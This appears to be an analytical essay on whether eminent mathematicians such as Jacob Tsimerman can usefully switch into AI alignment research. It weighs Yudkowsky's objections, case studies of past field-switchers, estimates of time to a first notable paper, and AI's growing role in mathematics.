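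Resolution says the alignment field lacks experienced researchers who can help found teams, even though MATS, a non-profit that trains alignment researchers, has supported more than 630 people. Resolution plans to hire experienced people rather than those who need substantial mentoring. An eminent mathematician has plenty of research experience but still needs mentoring in alignment, so she may not fit either description.

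### The dispute over recruiting proven geniuses

Tsimerman expects mathematicians to be useful because the main ideas are still missing. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he says of trying to build something without knowing the answers, "that's where mathematicians are extremely comfortable". In *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026), he also calls mathematics critical to a rigorous understanding of a technology's foundations. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes an essay arguing that many unsolved safety problems are "substantively mathematical". Levine ends each section of his survey with an open problem he considers accessible to mathematicians with no AI safety experience.

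Some people have suggested offering Fields medallists millions of dollars each to work on alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects this idea in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). In his view, paying "$5 million apiece to a bunch of legible geniuses", people whose talent is already obvious from their work elsewhere, is unlikely to produce great alignment work. He gives three reasons:

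- These people proved themselves in fields where others can quickly tell good results from bad ones, and they may do less well without that feedback.
- They chose a field where others could easily recognise their talent, even if humanity needed them more elsewhere.
- The abilities that alignment needs are rare, so most geniuses probably lack them.

Yudkowsky adds that neither the recruits nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad. But he concedes that very talented people have a better chance than a random person, especially if they are in their twenties, interested and well read. He is somewhat more hopeful about promising to pay large rewards for good work once it is done, and deciding separately whom to pay in advance.

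The concern about feedback has the most support from other fields. Thom moved into biology, where researchers could seldom test his ideas, and did less well than Mumford, who moved into computer vision and could check whether his method found the edges in an image.

The argument about choosing a recognisable field is weaker for people who volunteer. Tsimerman co-wrote a 2025 paper on ways AI could kill nearly everyone, and is switching fields just after winning his field's highest prize. This is evidence of his motivation, though not of his ability to do the new work.

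The rarity of suitable mathematicians matters less if recruiting is cheap. Suppose one in 50 eminent mathematicians has the necessary ability. Recruiting 100 of them at Yudkowsky's figure of $5 million each would cost $500 million, or $250 million for each of the two who have it. Giving all 100 a three-year trial at $300,000 a year each would cost $90 million, or $45 million for each of the two. Apart from Yudkowsky's $5 million, these figures are invented. Someone would still have to recognise which two were doing good work.

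Yudkowsky also has little hope for people who needed someone else to persuade them that alignment is hard. Critics reply that other fields don't work this way, since nobody expects researchers to have discovered climate change independently before working on it. Yudkowsky does see some use for talent from physics. In his picture of a world that survives, half of the people going into string theory chose alignment instead and made real progress, though most of them would presumably have started young.

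Resolution thinks theory makes it easier to recognise real progress, because researchers can test ideas with both proofs and experiments. This answers part of the objection, but a proof can establish that a theorem is true without establishing that it is relevant. Levine gives the example of an AI tool for proving inequalities that correctly proves a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted.

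MIRI's history also gives reason for caution. A participant in the online discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recalls that around 2012 to 2014 MIRI presented alignment as more of a mathematical problem than a programming one. It later mostly gave up on completing its technical programme in time. Another participant thinks many of the problems are ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agrees. But MIRI was small, so its experience doesn't show what dozens of leading mathematicians could do.

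Recruits could also do harm, since a mathematician who joins an AI company to work on safety could end up helping to make its models more capable. The academic who began the discussion worries that leading mathematicians are joining these companies without having considered the risk of catastrophe, and thinks it would be easier to talk them out of joining than to direct them into alignment research.

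Machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni compared Tsimerman's planned move to OpenAI to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager", according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. The objection is fair if the job wastes the recruit's particular skill. At MAISI, Tsimerman can at least choose mathematical problems, so the work is more likely to suit his skills.

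### Three researchers who moved

The table lists three people who moved into AI research from physics, computer science and mathematics. All three are well known, so they can't show how often such moves succeed. Choosing each person's first notable result is partly a matter of judgement.

| Researcher | Home field | Start of work on AI | Notable result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan | Theoretical physics | First paper by December 2018 | How language models improve with size, January 2020 | At least 1 year |
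| Scott Aaronson | Quantum computing theory | Joined OpenAI in June 2022 | A hidden mark for AI-written text, November 2022 | 5 months |
| Daniel Murfet | Pure mathematics | First paper by October 2020 | Stages in how small language models learn, February 2024 | At least 3 years |

Kaplan and his colleagues found that a language model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls in proportion to a fixed power of its size. With enough data, a model ten times larger had about 16 percent lower loss. Physicists often work with such power laws, and the experiments gave quick answers. But the result was about making models more capable, not safer.

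Aaronson used probability and cryptography. A language model gives every possible next word *i* a probability, *p*ᵢ. His scheme uses a secret key and the preceding words to give each word an apparently random number, *r*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, then picks the word with the largest *r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ).

Suppose two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If their random numbers are 0.5 and 0.6, the words score 0.42 and 0.08, so the computer picks the likelier word. If the numbers are 0.1 and 0.9, the words score 0.06 and 0.59, so it picks the other. Over many choices, each word appears about as often as its probability predicts, so readers notice nothing. But the chosen words tend to have high random numbers, and anyone with the key can detect this.

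Aaronson succeeded quickly because identifying AI-written text was a precise problem that suited his skills. That work is useful, but it doesn't make a powerful system pursue the right goals.

Murfet uses techniques from his home field in *singular learning theory*, which applies algebraic geometry to models in which many different internal settings produce the same behaviour. Resolution says he left a tenured post to direct research at Timaeus, a non-profit that applies the theory to alignment, and describes his programme as one of the few that connect pure theory to uses in models with a billion or more internal settings. Murfet is one of Resolution's founders, so this isn't an independent assessment.

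### How long a 45-year-old mathematician might take

Suppose a 45-year-old mathematician moves into alignment full-time in January 2027. After her first paper there, she publishes three a year, about the rate that Borjas and Doran found for Fields medallists aged 40 to 59. A competent paper is one that insiders consider sound, and a notable one is a hit paper.

If each paper has a probability *p* of being a hit, the chance of at least one hit among *n* papers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

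| Milestone | Fast estimate | Slow estimate | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First competent paper | 6 months | 2.9 years | Fast: the shortest research residency at MATS. Slow: Borjas and Doran's usual gap of 0.8 years between papers in Soviet-style fields, plus the 2.1 years that a first move out of those fields added after 1992 |
| Even chance of a notable paper | About 3 years | About 13 years | Fast: 9 papers at the 7.4% hit rate that Hill and colleagues found for the smallest pivots. Slow: 32 papers at their 2.2% rate for the largest |

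She would therefore publish a first competent paper between mid-2027 and late 2029, and her chance of having published a notable one would reach 50% sometime between 2030 and 2040. Szilard took about three years to produce an important result in biology, Hopfield took about four, and Mumford took two to six in computer vision. These are all near the fast end, as we would expect from a list of successes.

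The fast estimate is optimistic because it assumes that she suffers no pivot penalty and can publish within a short residency. MATS participants have co-written more than 215 papers, about one for every three people the program has supported, so many may not publish quickly. The slow estimate is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that the penalty never fades. Neither estimate measures whether her work makes AI safer, since a widely cited paper may do little to improve alignment.

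She may not have 13 years. According to Resolution, AI systems far more capable than people could arrive within a few years, and it is difficult to influence how companies build AI in the next two or three. Other forecasts of when AI will automate research extend over decades. The table shows her chance of a notable paper by the end of 2029, three years after she moves.

| Progress by the end of 2029 | Papers | Chance of a notable one |
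|---|---|---|
| Starts quickly, with no pivot penalty | 8 | 46% |
| Starts quickly, with the full penalty | 8 | 16% |
| Starts slowly, with the full penalty | 1 | 2% |

If AI automates most research by 2030, recruiters have strong reason to prefer people who can start on a suitable problem immediately. If automation takes until the 2040s, even someone who learns the field slowly could do many years of useful work. But young researchers would also have time to become experienced in alignment, which weakens the case for spending heavily on eminent scientists from other fields.

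Human judgement may remain valuable after AI can do much of the routine work. Resolution plans to have experienced researchers decide which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, because it thinks current models lack the best researchers' judgement. A newcomer from mathematics may be good at choosing definitions, but she still has to learn which questions matter for alignment.

### AI as a tutor and as a competitor

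AI tools might help switchers learn faster, but trials have had mixed results. Greg Kestin and colleagues reported in 2025 that Harvard students learned about twice as much physics from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class, and usually in less time. In a 2026 trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 programmers worked with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not reliably faster, and they scored 50 percent on a later quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to learn more than those who let it do the work.

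These trials covered a few hours of learning at most. An AI tutor could teach a mathematician entering alignment the facts she needs, but she also needs to learn which problems are worth years of work. She could use AI to check whether someone has already proved a result, which would save insiders time. But if she learned little herself, she would struggle to notice when the AI was wrong.

Faster learning would help more with her first paper than with a notable one. If AI halved the 2.1 years that the move adds, the slow estimate for a competent paper would fall from 2.9 years to about 1.9. The estimate for a notable paper would fall only from about 13 years to 12, because most of that time comes from the low hit rate.

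AI is also starting to compete with mathematicians. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In July a mathematician at Anthropic said its model Claude Fable had found a counterexample to another well-known conjecture. Tsimerman expects AI to surpass professional mathematicians at their current work very soon. Many of the more than 20 mathematicians interviewed were more optimistic, and a fair number said AI had helped their research in limited ways.

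In February, before these results, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer called mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea (The Indian Express, *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, 2026). Solving a famous problem doesn't necessarily require a new concept, but the results make skill at proving theorems a less secure reason to recruit someone.

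The alignment problems easiest for a mathematician to start on may also be the easiest for AI to solve. Levine's problems are attractive because he states them precisely and they require little background, and both features also help an AI system. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* reports that AI models generated more than 100 pages of open problems while Levine was writing his survey. So AI can now come up with problems too, although someone still has to decide which ones matter.

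Mathematicians may therefore be more useful for deciding what to prove than for proving it. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* describes an open letter in which twenty-five leading mathematicians argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) says the relative value of different kinds of mathematical work is changing rapidly, and calls for partnerships that include AI safety. So an eminent mathematician who is good at finding the right concepts may be a better recruit than one who is mainly good at difficult proofs.

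As AI gets better at proving theorems, mathematics also loses less when a mathematician leaves for alignment, because AI may soon prove the theorems she would have worked on. But this doesn't make her any better at alignment.

### Whom to recruit, and on what terms

Recruiters should start with a problem and look for someone whose methods suit it. They could ask several alignment researchers to describe questions that need algebraic geometry, probability or statistical physics, and then approach people who know those subjects. A scientist's eminence would help mainly in attracting students, money and attention. Tsimerman, for example, told a reporter for Understanding AI that he was trying to direct people into AI safety while he had some publicity.

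Many programmes would end before a mathematician at the slow end of the estimate, who needs 2.9 years, had published anything. PIBBSS ran a six-week residency on mathematical approaches to alignment in early 2026, and MATS's standard programme lasts 12 weeks. The longest MATS residency lasts two years, as do the postdoctoral posts that PrincInt offers with Toronto's Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre. A better arrangement would be a short trial with insiders, followed by at least three years of support if both sides wanted to continue. The mathematician should also be able to return to her university, since a good mathematician could easily turn out to be poorly suited to alignment.

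Yudkowsky's idea of paying researchers after they produce results might suit tenured mathematicians, who have a salary while they learn. Younger people may be unable to work for years without pay, so a funder who relied only on such rewards could exclude the group Yudkowsky considers most promising.

MAISI begins its first research semester in January 2027 and plans to teach theorists through seminars and working groups, much as Delbrück's phage course taught newcomers together. It could record when each recruit starts, what they work on and when they first produce a result that established alignment researchers use. If it also tracked recruits who leave, later recruiters would have a success rate that covers everyone who started.
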